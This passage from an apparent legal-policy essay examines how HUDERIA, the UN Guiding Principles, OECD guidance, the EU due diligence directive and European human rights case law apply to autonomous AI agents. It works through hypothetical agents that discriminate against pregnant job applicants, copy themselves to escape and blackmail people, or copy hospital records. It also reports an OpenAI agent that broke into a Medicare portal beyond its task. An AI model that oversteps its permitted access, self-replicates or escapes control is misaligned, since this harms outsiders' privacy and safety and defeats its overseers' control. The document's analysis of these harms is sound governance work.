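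HUDERIA is also unfinished. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* reports that experts discussed an online tool and the needs of private companies in February 2026. When the model appeared that April, guidance on roles and responsibilities and on stakeholder engagement was still to come. A new steering committee on digital technologies has taken over the work, and the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists a June working group session on a further component.

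### The hiring agent under HUDERIA

Suppose the retailer had carried out a HUDERIA assessment before giving the agent its forty vacancies. The retailer would start by describing the agent's purpose, its data and the degree of human involvement. It could list the application forms but not the other data, because the agent would choose which websites to search. It would also have to record that a recruiter would see the shortlist but not the rejected applicants.

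Several of COBRA's risk factors would then apply. The Council of Europe uses a recruitment tool as an example of a system with a high-impact function. COBRA's questions also cover past discrimination in the sector, techniques that make a system hard to predict, and whether operators know enough to intervene. One question is whether the system has a high level of operational "autonomy". The guidance warns that people may supervise such a system in name while it does nearly all the work, which gives an "illusory" sense of oversight. The recruiter fits this description well. COBRA also covers design features that stop a system from exceeding its intended scope by itself, which are similar to the constraints in paragraph 103.

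The retailer would next identify the harms, chiefly discrimination and intrusion into private life. Being refused a job because of pregnancy is a serious harm. The number of people affected might be small for forty vacancies, but much larger if the developer sold the same agent to hundreds of employers. The harm would be hard to reverse once other people had taken the jobs. The retailer could estimate the probability of discrimination by giving the agent pairs of invented applicants who differed only in whether their social media posts mentioned a pregnancy.

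With harms this serious, the retailer should go on to the later parts of the method. It might consult former applicants, a trade union and a disability organisation, any of whom could ask whether the agent would look people up online. HUDERIA's preferred order of responses is to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position and finally to compensate them. For the hiring agent, this could mean:

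- **Avoid:** remove the agent's access to the web.
- **Mitigate:** have a recruiter check a sample of the rejected applications.
- **Restore:** reconsider applicants whom the agent wrongly rejected.
- **Compensate:** pay those who can no longer have the job.

The assessment would probably have identified this harm, even though no person chose it, because discrimination is a familiar risk in recruitment. It might have missed a less familiar harm, such as the agent impersonating the retailer's manager to get information from an applicant's doctor. Removing web access and any other means of contacting outsiders would help prevent both. Limiting what an autonomous agent can do is often more useful than listing more possible harms, because the limits also reduce risks that nobody has thought of.

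### Severe but uncertain harm

The trading agent is a harder test of the method. Before it escaped, a developer might have considered self-copying very serious but very unlikely. COBRA allows a team to skip the later steps if the harms it has identified are "insignificant or unlikely", so the team could set aside a grave harm because of its low probability. HUDERIA also links probability to the available information that a risk is likely to materialise. There may be little information about a new kind of system, and a team could wrongly conclude from the lack of evidence that the system is safe.

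Other parts of the guidance support more caution. The Council of Europe treats the use of techniques that nobody has validated for a similar purpose as a heightened risk factor. It recommends compensating measures such as closer human oversight, independent expert review or a carefully supervised pilot. It also advises teams to consider reversibility, as well as harms that are grave but affect few people.

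HUDERIA lets users decide how to combine these factors. Suppose a team scores severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. An agent's escape might score 5 (5 × 1), the same as a minor error in its daily reports (1 × 5), even though the developer could correct the reports but might never recover the agent. A better rule, which HUDERIA allows but does not require, would call for a full assessment of every grave and irreversible harm, however improbable it seemed.

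Its question about out-of-scope use has a similar weakness. It covers malfunction, misuse and malicious application. An agent that works as designed but chooses a harmful way to reach a legitimate goal does not fit neatly into any of these, though a team could treat it as a malfunction. The question about autonomy is more helpful, but it focuses on interactions with affected people that humans do not fully control, and the hospital's patients never interacted with the internal agent. A team assessing that agent would have to interpret the questions broadly.

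### Can such general duties direct a regulator?

The reasons for choosing a framework treaty included the risk of premature detail and the need to attract more states. Stoyanova reports another from the 2020 feasibility study, that rigid regulation could obstruct innovation. The drafters acknowledge in the Explanatory Report that AI would bring challenges they could not yet foresee.

Autonomous agents are a good argument for this approach. The negotiators finished their work before companies routinely left agents to work overnight, yet the duties to monitor, reassess and assign responsibility apply to those agents without a change to the text. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is much more precise, but it does not cover the trading agent or the internal agent.

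Stoyanova argues that abstract wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations. The principles can also guide how human rights law develops, since the European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. A court might therefore use Article 8 or 16 of the Framework Convention to decide what a government should have done about a dangerous agent.

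The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe described the draft treaty as often containing "very general and abstract provisions". The Convention requires governments to ensure "adequate" oversight, to require testing "where appropriate" and to take "due account" of the severity of potential impacts. If a laboratory's engineers asked whether they could leave an agent running overnight with internet access, two competent regulators could apply these terms and give opposite answers.

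General duties work better after harm has occurred. Once the hospital's records had been copied, a court could look at what the laboratory knew, what precautions were available and whether the government had required any of them. It could conclude that unsupervised access to other people's networks called for more than an ethical guideline without setting an exact threshold. A regulator trying to prevent the break-in has to set that threshold in advance, and a company needs to know what it is.

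Article 6 leaves that task to national law, and the Conference of the Parties could help by recommending common interpretations. For autonomous systems, the most useful additions would be rules on which permissions an agent may have without human approval, how quickly someone must be able to stop it, and which changes require a new test. The Convention gives governments good grounds for adopting such rules, but a government that adopted none could still claim to be following the Convention's principles, and its regulator would have little to enforce until something went wrong.

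## Would corporate human rights due diligence catch a harm that no person chose?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should look for harm its work might do to people's rights and try to prevent it, on its own initiative and whatever national law requires. John Ruggie developed the Principles largely with mines, factories and supply chains in mind, where a manager has usually chosen or tolerated the harmful conduct. An autonomous agent may cause harm without anyone having done either.

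Due diligence could still catch much of this harm, because under the Principles a company is responsible for the effects of its activities, even those nobody intended. It works best when the harm is familiar and the company has examined what its agent can do, but it works badly when the company has only hours to react or has never considered the harm.

### The government's part

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) begin by restating the duty of states to protect human rights. Under Principle 1, a state must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies within its territory or jurisdiction.

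Under Principle 2, a state should make clear that it expects companies based there to respect human rights in all their operations. According to the commentary, human rights law in 2011 did not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities abroad or forbid them to do so. The lack of a general requirement matters for AI agents because they can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one nearby. The government of the country where the harm occurs may have little power over the developer, and the developer's government may not regard the harm as its concern.

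Under Principle 3, a state should enforce laws that make companies respect human rights, check periodically whether those laws are adequate, and fill any gaps. It should also make sure that company law helps companies respect human rights, give them guidance, and encourage or, where appropriate, require them to report on their human rights impacts. The commentary recommends a "smart mix" of binding and voluntary measures. A government that reviewed its laws periodically might notice before a disaster, for example, that its computer crime law punishes only people who meant to break in, and so does not clearly cover a company whose AI agent broke in unprompted.

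### The company's steps

Principles 17 to 21 set out the steps of human rights due diligence. They resemble the risk cycle in Article 16 of the Convention, but they apply to companies directly and do not depend on any government's ratification.

A laboratory's risk register might list lawsuits, stolen models and bad press. Principle 17 lets a company build due diligence into such a register, provided the register also covers risks to other people, such as the hospital patients whose records the internal agent copied. Due diligence should begin as early as possible in a new activity and continue as the risks change.

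Under Principle 18, the company assesses risks by identifying who might suffer, which rights are at stake and how the activity could affect them. It should use human rights expertise and consult the people concerned. It repeats the assessment periodically, before major changes and when circumstances change. The retailer with the hiring agent could easily consult job applicants because it knows who they are, but the laboratory could not consult the patients of a hospital that nobody had thought of. In such cases, the commentary suggests consulting credible independent experts. A hospital's head of computer security, for example, could have described what an intruder might find.

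Principle 19 then requires the company to give someone at the right level responsibility for acting on the findings, with a budget and a role in decisions. For the internal agent, that person would need the power to stop an overnight job. A policy team that heard about the job the next morning would be too late to prevent the harm, even if its assessment had been excellent.

Under Principle 20, a company's tracking should draw on feedback from inside and outside the company, including from the people affected. Complaints are a poor source of feedback about autonomous agents. The pregnant applicants do not know that the agent dropped them, and the patients do not know that it copied their records. The company would therefore have to rely much more on the agent's logs, and on people or software that read them.

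Under Principle 21, a company should be prepared to explain publicly how it addresses its effects on human rights, and should report formally if there is a risk of severe harm. It should give enough information for others to judge its response, without endangering anyone or revealing legitimate commercial secrets, but the Principle sets no deadline.

All of this applies to every company. Under Principle 14, small firms may use simpler procedures, but according to the commentary, a small firm whose impacts are severe needs measures to match. A five-person company that released a trading agent able to rent its own servers could not use its size as an excuse for failing to check whether the agent copied itself.

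### Does a developer cause what its agent does?

The Principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm, and what the company should do depends on which applies. They call a company's ability to change another party's harmful conduct "leverage".

| The company's involvement | What it should do about the harm | Should it help provide a remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | Yes |
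| It contributes to the harm | Stop its contribution and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Yes |
| A business relationship directly links the harm to its operations, products or services | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship | Not required, though it may |

If a company sets an agent to work on its own computers and fails to restrain it, that is most naturally something the company has done, because the commentary counts omissions among a company's own activities. A developer whose agent did something unprompted might argue that the agent caused the harm and the company was only linked to it. But a direct link runs through a business relationship, which the commentary defines as one with a business partner, an organisation in the value chain or some other entity. An agent fits that definition badly, since it signs no contracts and cannot compensate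 anyone.

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) supports this reading. It applies the OECD's voluntary standards for multinational companies, which the OECD aligned with the UN Principles, to the development and use of AI. In one example, "Company V" develops and deploys a generative model, trains it on users' private data without properly informing them, and fails to prevent the data from leaking into the model's answers. The OECD concludes that Company V is causing the harm to privacy, even though nobody at the company chose to reveal a particular user's secrets.

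Company V was careless, but the answer may be no different for a more careful developer. According to the commentary on Principle 22, even a company with the best policies may cause or contribute to harm that it "has not foreseen or been able to prevent", and if it identifies such harm it should take an active part in putting it right. Under the Principles, a company can therefore cause harm without being at fault. The laboratory with the internal agent should help the hospital's patients even if it took every sensible precaution. A court might still refuse to award the patients damages, because the Principles leave legal liability to national law.

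The escaped trading agent poses a different problem for this scheme, because its developer caused or contributed to the blackmail but cannot follow the instruction to stop the harm. The developer can still help investigators recognise the copies, warn likely victims and ask hosting companies to shut down the servers. In its advice on suspending a dangerous system, the OECD accepts that recovery may be impossible in extreme cases, and mentions working with governments and other companies on an industry-wide response. Almost all the useful due diligence for such a system has to happen before it escapes.

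### What can a company foresee?

Foreseeability matters more in judging what a company should have done beforehand. The OECD asks developers to consider the known or reasonably foreseeable circumstances of a system's intended use, and foreseeable misuse. But an AI agent can cause harm even when its user uses it as intended.

The company therefore has to consider the agent's abilities and permissions as well as its task, as in an assessment under Article 16. Doing so would have given it enough reason to cut the internal agent's internet connection or limit it to approved sites.

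A company can also foresee more as evidence accumulates. The OECD's examples of likely impacts include cases where there are already many reports of bad actors misusing similar systems. Reports of agents breaking into computers unprompted ought to count in the same way. On 24 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, issued a public notice about the emerging risks of agents after OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face's systems during a test. A developer whose agent broke into someone's network after that date would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

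The first company to develop a new AI ability has no reports from others to consult, so it depends on its own records. When an agent tries to get past an access restriction and fails, the attempt is a useful warning to the developer that the agent may try again. If nobody reads the logs, the company misses its best evidence of what the agent may do next.

Some precautions require very little foresight. The OECD suggests that a company that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one, and that companies can release systems gradually as evidence about the risks emerges. Both measures limit the damage from harms the company did not foresee. They also slow the company down, and because the guidance is voluntary, a company racing its competitors can decide that it is confident enough to skip these precautions.

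### Who acts when several companies are involved?

The hiring agent could easily have three companies behind it: a laboratory that trained the underlying model, a software firm that used the model to build the agent, and the retailer that deployed it. Each company could blame the other two for the harm.

The retailer most clearly causes the discrimination, because it was filling its own vacancies and let the agent decide who reached the shortlist. The software firm probably contributes. In the OECD's "Company X" example, a firm sells a worker-monitoring system to a customer that uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the design lacked safeguards, and the customer had a bad record. The seller would not be a contributor if an academic institution obtained the same system for a study but secretly monitored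 its own staff, because the seller had no reason to expect that.

The hiring agent falls between these two examples. Recruitment is a legitimate use, and the retailer may have a clean record. But discrimination is among the best-known risks of recruitment software, and the firm gave the agent unrestricted access to applicants' social media. That should be enough to make the firm's contribution substantial, as the OECD requires. If the firm had blocked such searches and the retailer had removed the block, the firm might be linked to the harm without having contributed to it.

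The laboratory is probably linked to the harm too, at least at first, but the OECD treats involvement as something that develops over time. A company that knows a business partner is harming people, but continues the relationship and does nothing to reduce the harm, may come to contribute to it. If the laboratory learned from several customers that its model tended to screen out pregnant applicants, and kept supplying the model unchanged, it would struggle to argue that it was only linked to the harm.

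A company that is only linked to harm need not help provide a remedy, so every company in the chain has a reason to describe its role that way. No regulator or court decides what role a company played unless national law provides for it. But the OECD says one company's responsibility should not shift to another, so the retailer's failure would not excuse the software firm.

The companies also have very different amounts of leverage. A laboratory that runs the model on its own servers can change it, restrict it or cut off a customer within minutes. The retailer can complain or switch to another developer, but the OECD acknowledges that switching may be difficult or impossible because so few companies develop general-purpose AI. The OECD therefore suggests concentrating on "control points", the few companies on which many others depend, and checking that they carry out due diligence themselves.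 Retailers would then not each have to examine the model, but these checks would not reveal that the software firm had connected a well-tested model to social media, so someone still has to examine the finished agent.

A private individual who runs an agent at home has no responsibility under the Guiding Principles, which apply only to states and businesses. The developer still has a responsibility, and there may be no other company to share it.

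### Rare catastrophes and frequent harms

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every risk at once should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. The commentary on Principle 14 bases severity on scale, scope and reversibility, much as HUDERIA does.

Principle 24 does not mention probability. The UN human rights office advised in its 2012 interpretive guide to the corporate responsibility to respect human rights that a low probability does not offset high severity. The OECD gives probability more weight by ranking risks on severity and likelihood together. A company facing one unlikely but very severe risk and one likely but less severe risk should show that it is monitoring both. It can then respond first to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

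Suppose a developer's customer service agent wrongly reveals the home addresses of 50 people a year, and another of its agents might escape and expose the private messages of a million people. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected number of victims is 1,000 a year, so the escape takes priority even when harms are weighted by probability. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected number falls to 10, and the address leaks take priority. But nobody can reliably tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth for a new kind of agent. A company that wanted to postpone expensive containment work could pick the lower figure, and it would be hard to prove the company wrong.

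Putting severity first avoids this problem, but a sufficiently terrible scenario could then always take priority, however far-fetched, while real people waited for the company to stop publishing their addresses. Severity also depends on more than the number of people affected, since one leaked address could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner. Principle 24 is easier to defend as a rule about the order of work, because the company should still address all its harmful effects in the end. It also makes sense to rank a catastrophe only if the agent's actual abilities could plausibly lead to it.

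Ranking by severity therefore tends to place rare catastrophes high, but only those on the company's list. The commentary describes severity as relative to the other impacts the company has identified. A team that worked through the internationally recognised human rights one by one might never write down "loss of control", because there is no right against it. The team would first have to ask what a system that nobody could stop might do, and then whose privacy, livelihood or life that would affect. Companies are more likely to miss catastrophic risks when listing impacts than when ranking them.

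### What the UN and the OECD have said about agents

The UN bodies responsible for the Guiding Principles have so far concentrated on other uses of AI. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies the Principles to governments and companies that buy and use AI but do not develop it. The Working Group, a panel of independent experts, drew on more than 75 written submissions. It found that many businesses are only beginning to understand how the AI they use affects human rights, and affirmed that the Principles apply at every stage of an AI system's life.

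The Working Group's report deals mainly with "narrow AI", meaning systems for specific tasks. A conventional program for ranking job applications fits that description better than an agent that decides for itself to search social media. The Working Group criticised the Convention for letting each state decide to what extent, "if at all", its measures would apply to private companies in general. This criticism overstates the states' freedom, because a party would still have to address private-sector risks by some means.

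The Working Group left AI developers to B-Tech, a project in which the UN human rights office explains how the Principles apply to technology companies. B-Tech issued its main papers on generative AI in 2023, before companies routinely let agents work unsupervised. Its earlier work on remedies still has some influence, since the OECD used a 2021 B-Tech paper for its list of ways to put right harm that AI causes, from compensation and apologies to shutting down the system.

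The UN human rights chief came closer to addressing such harms in a report of 18 June 2026 on what states owe people throughout the AI lifecycle. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, due diligence should be able to capture indirect and cumulative effects from "multiple AI agents". The High Commissioner also recommends a precautionary approach, in which governments would avoid or ban high-risk uses whose dangers nobody can effectively reduce. The examples are policing, border control, welfare and military uses, so the precaution depends on what a system is used for. They would not include an agent doing research for its own developer, however much freedom it had.

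The OECD's guidance is the most detailed of these texts, and unlike the Working Group's report, it covers developers, their suppliers and business users. It has no section on AI agents or loss of control, but several of its suggestions would help with both. It warns that two systems that are harmless separately may do harm when they interact without safeguards. It tells developers to consider risks before deployment, including misuse arising from internal use. It also recommends ways to override or deactivate a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use, and a response plan that sets out in advance who may make which decisions.

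The OECD deliberately avoided a fixed list of dangers so that its guidance would not go out of date. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance fails to identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. This criticism is especially strong for autonomous agents. The guidance includes recruitment among its examples of high-risk uses, but a retailer already knows that recruitment can be discriminatory. Nothing in the guidance would lead a company to ask whether its agent might copy itself if it had not already considered the possibility.

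### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to obtain non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

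The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes the data as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. It also reports that OpenAI's public account in September did not confirm the prime minister's statement that the agent had written files to the server. The company's email to Services Australia, which came to light later, had already mentioned the test file. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

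OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August during a review, after the Hugging Face break-in, of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after it arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

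Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government's slow handling of the email does not excuse the company, since officials could not investigate a breach they did not know about. When the Australian Signals Directorate published its warning about agents in July, it did not know that one had entered a government system five weeks earlier.

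The main right at stake was privacy. On the available evidence, the agent did not interfere with any patient's privacy, so the harm to human rights was probably potential rather than actual, but due diligence covers both. The potential harm was serious because the agent had looked for non-public medical data and had shown that it could get past a government agency's defences. An agent that altered or deleted files in a health insurer's systems could also affect people's rights to health and social security.

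OpenAI "caused" whatever harm there was, as the Guiding Principles use the word, because it ran its own agent for its own purposes and no customer or supplier stood between it and the portal. At each step of due diligence, the company would have faced questions that it could have answered before 18 June or soon after.

An assessment under Principle 18 before the run would have covered what the agent could reach on the internet and what it might do if the figures it needed were not public. The task itself was harmless, and the danger came from combining it with internet access, hacking ability and weakened safeguards. Anthropic had reported concerning behaviour by an internal model that spring, so this kind of harm was foreseeable, though the agent's choice of portal was not. The company could have consulted people who protect health data about what a break-in would expose.

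To act on the findings under Principle 19, the company would have had to decide who was responsible for outsiders' safety during such runs and what the agent must never do. It could have limited the agent to approved websites or to stored copies of public pages. It could also have used software to halt the run as soon as the agent tried to obtain non-public data. The run would then have ended with the failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare, before the agent reached the Medicare portal.

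Under Principle 20, OpenAI should have asked how it would learn that a run had gone wrong. It evidently kept good enough records to reconstruct the breach, but it took almost eight weeks to discover the breach, and did so only after a different incident prompted a search. No team of people could read the logs of billions of runs, so OpenAI would have had to rely mostly on automatic monitoring for attempts at unauthorised access.

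Under Principle 21, OpenAI would have been expected to consider whom to tell and whether they had enough information to judge its response. It offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, which was the right sort of communication but came late. The Principle would not have helped the government much in proving that it was late, because it sets no time limit and seems to envisage public accounts of a company's policies more than urgent warnings. The OECD is somewhat stricter, asking companies to communicate "in a timely" manner with people affected by the harm they cause and to share information about incidents with governments. A fixed deadline can be much more useful, such as the five days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

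Principle 22 calls for remediation only when someone's human rights have actually been harmed, and no patient's appear to have been. OpenAI's main task was to help the agency secure the portal and to make a repeat less likely, which the OECD also lists as a form of remedy. If investigators later found that the agent had copied personal records, the company should help the people affected, even if it had not foreseen the breach.

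The breach also tested the government under Principle 3. Australia responded with the kind of review that the Principle calls for, setting up a taskforce and a rapid review and planning AI safety legislation for 2027. It already promotes due diligence. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the government office that promotes the OECD's standards for business, describes the OECD's guidance as the most comprehensive available on AI risk management. But no general Australian law requires companies to follow it. The Convention would not have helped even if it had been in force, because Australia, which took part in the negotiations, had not signed it by late October 2026.

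### Where due diligence is binding

A few countries have made human rights due diligence mandatory. France has required it of its largest companies since 2017. Germany's supply chain act, in force since 2023, covers a company's own business and its suppliers but not what customers do with its products. Norway's Transparency Act of 2022 follows the OECD's approach most closely and applies to much smaller firms. A Norwegian retailer that used the hiring agent would have to look for potential harm from its own activities and harm linked to its suppliers.

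The most ambitious law is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024. The OECD matches the directive's articles to each of its own six due diligence steps, from company policy to remedy. The EU postponed the directive in 2025 and cut it back sharply in early 2026, before it applied to anyone.

| | As adopted in 2024 | As amended in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
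| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Start date for companies | In stages from 2027 to 2029 | July 2029 |
| Regular review of measures | At least every year | At least every five years, or sooner if there is reason to doubt that they work |
| Victims' claims for damages | Under an EU-wide liability rule | Under national law |

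Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta easily exceed the threshold for non-EU companies. OpenAI and Anthropic may well do so by 2029 if their European sales keep growing. Mistral, the best-known European developer, has far fewer than 5,000 employees, and the small firm behind the trading agent would fall far below the threshold. The directive selects companies by size, whereas under Principle 14 a small company that can do severe harm should take measures proportionate to that harm. Size is a reasonable guide to the harm a clothing company might do through its suppliers, but a poor one for AI agents, because a handful of people can build and release them.

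The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". The chain includes suppliers, but downstream it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of products by partners working for the company. It excludes what customers do with a product, so the hiring agent's developer would have no duty under the directive to look for discrimination by the retailers that bought the agent. A very large retailer would have such a duty, because recruitment is part of its own operations. If the developer ran the agent on its own servers as a service, a regulator could try to argue that the agent's work was part of the developer's operations, but the developer could fairly reply that it was merely serving a customer.

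The directive covers internal agents more clearly. When a laboratory uses an agent to improve its next model, the work is part of its own operations, and the rights that the directive protects include privacy. A developer above the threshold would therefore have to look for the risk to the hospital's patients even if it never sold the agent. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act and the Convention cover internal use, so the directive could be most useful there.

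The AI Act separately requires some users of high-risk systems to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary retailer that used AI for recruitment would be exempt.

If the directive had applied to OpenAI in June 2026, a national authority could have asked how the company assessed the risks of its internal agents, and fined it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it had not assessed them properly. The authority could have done this even though the break-in happened in Australia, because the directive is not limited to harm inside the EU. A five-year review cycle would have been far too slow for agents that change every few months, so the authority would have had to rely on the duty to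 review sooner when new risks appear. It could not have penalised the company under the directive for waiting 29 days to tell Services Australia, because the directive sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

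## Does existing human rights law already oblige states to regulate such systems?

Older human rights treaties already bind most governments, even though the Convention is not in force, the Guiding Principles are voluntary, and the EU's due diligence directive will not apply to companies until July 2029. These treaties include a duty to protect people from harm by others, and courts have worked out what it requires in cases about a murder, an explosion, a mudslide and toxic waste. The cases support a duty to regulate AI agents that a government knows to be dangerous. They give weaker support for a duty to prevent a catastrophe that experts still disagree about, such as human extinction caused by AI.

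### Known victims and dangerous activities

The narrowest version of the duty comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1998. Paul Paget-Lewis, a former teacher, had become fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He followed the boy home and stole documents to learn more about him. The family contacted the police regularly for about a year. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet.

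The Court held that a state can violate the right to life by failing to protect one person from another, if the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and failed to do what they reasonably could. The Osmans lost on this point by 17 votes to three. The police could have searched the man's home or tried to have him detained under mental health law, but the judges were not satisfied that either step would have stopped him, according to the part of the reasoning reproduced in Police Human Rights Resources' *Osman v. The United Kingdom*.

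This test is useful only once someone has noticed the danger. If the copies of the trading agent locked a hospital's computers and demanded money, the police would know that particular patients were in immediate danger and would have to do what they could. But before the agent escaped, there was no identifiable victim, so *Osman* alone would not have required the government to regulate the developer.

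The Court recognised a broader duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* in 2004. In April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, beside a slum. According to E-Law Resources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, 39 people died, including nine relatives of the man who brought the case. Two years earlier, an expert report had warned that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The city council had opposed an attempt to close the site temporarily.

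The Court held that states must have laws and institutions that deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, the rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and require everyone involved to take practical precautions. The rules must also suit the activity and its risk to life, and include a way to identify failures. The public has a right to information about the danger. The Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life because its authorities knew or should have known about the methane and had not taken the necessary steps.

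Turkey had objected that, on such a broad reading, merely living near an airport or a munitions factory could give rise to a violation. The Court replied that the nature of the risk and the identity of whoever caused it help decide whether the state is responsible in a particular case, but do not prevent the duty from arising. The duty applies to any activity that may endanger life, "whether public or not". The tip was public, so the Court did not need that phrase to decide the case, but it relied on the phrase later, when the polluters were private.

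### A mudslide and decades of illegal waste

The danger need not come from human activity. Tyrnauz, a Russian town in the Caucasus, lies on two tributaries known for mudslides, according to a case summary by the UN Environment Programme. In July 2000 mudslides killed eight people there. The authorities had not repaired a protective dam damaged by an earlier mudslide. The Court unanimously found a violation of the right to life, according to Housing Rights Watch's *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*.

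In its overview of its work in 2008, the European Court of Human Rights emphasised that states' duties differ between natural disasters and dangerous activities. A state has more freedom to decide how to respond to a natural disaster, because nobody can prevent the event itself. AI development belongs with dangerous activities, since people choose to do it and a government can stop them. An escaped agent is harder to classify because it may be as difficult to stop as a mudslide. But a government that had allowed the agent to be developed without any rules could not reasonably claim the extra freedom it would have after a natural disaster.

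*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is the closest of these cases to the problem of AI. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned waste, mostly on private land, in an area near Naples called the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"). About 2.9 million people lived in the 90 affected municipalities. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal groups described it to a parliamentary commission, but the state kept his evidence secret until 2013. Studies published from 2004 onwards found raised rates of cancer without proving that the waste was the cause.

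The Court did not require proof of a causal link between the pollution and each person's illness, which Italy argued was missing. The risk was "real" because the waste contained substances known to cause cancer, and "imminent" because the residents had lived among it for years. Citing a precautionary approach, the Court said that uncertainty about the effects on a particular person did not remove the duty, since investigating the risk was one of its most important parts. Otherwise, a state could avoid its obligations by failing to investigate.

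Italy should have mapped the contamination, studied its effects on health, acted against the dumping and told residents about the danger in good time. The Court gave it two years from when the judgment became final to carry out general measures, including a comprehensive strategy and independent monitoring.

AI laboratories may use internal agents on private property, out of officials' sight and under no specific rules, as happened with the dumping. A government that had never asked its laboratories what their agents could do would therefore find it hard to plead ignorance. But the judges based the duty on a general risk that had been "known for a long time", and did not say how much evidence would be enough to create a duty for an entirely new risk.

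Corina Heri's *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* (2025) singles out the judgment's focus on the right to life. The Court has not extended that focus to all pollution. In May 2025, it ruled on a complaint by 153 people about a foundry near Salerno and found a violation of the right to respect for private life (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Private Life and Right to Life at Risk*). Doughty Street Chambers reports that the Court saw no need to examine the right to life separately, mainly because of a distinction it had drawn in *Cannavacciuolo*.

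Private life is also the more relevant right for the patients whose records the internal agent copied and the people whom the trading agent blackmailed. Two 2008 judgments against Finland would help them. In *I v. Finland*, a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at a public hospital had read her patient file, but the hospital's records could not show who had opened it. The Court held that Finland had failed to secure the file against unauthorised access. In *K.U. v. Finland*, the Court ruled against Finland because the law did not let the police make a service provider identify whoever had posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. States therefore already have duties to protect medical data and to make people who commit serious abuse online traceable. However, tracing the trading agent's copies might lead only to a rented server, with nobody to prosecute.

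### The UN's broader test

Outside Europe, the main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the treaty, explained the right to life in its General Comment 36 in 2018. Under the comment, states must exercise due diligence to protect people from others whose conduct is not attributable to the state. This duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations", and a state may be in breach even if nobody dies. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) explains that states must have laws or other measures to protect life from all foreseeable threats, including those from private actors.

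This is broader than the *Osman* test, because a government can foresee a danger without knowing who will suffer or when. After AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems in 2026, for example, governments could foresee that another agent might break into a hospital's systems. If it disabled equipment, patients could die. A government that left developers free to run such agents without precautions would struggle to show due diligence.

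General comments are not binding, although courts and governments often treat them as persuasive. The comment also does not specify how likely a threat must be to be "reasonably foreseeable", which matters most for the gravest predictions about AI.

### The argument for a duty to prevent catastrophe

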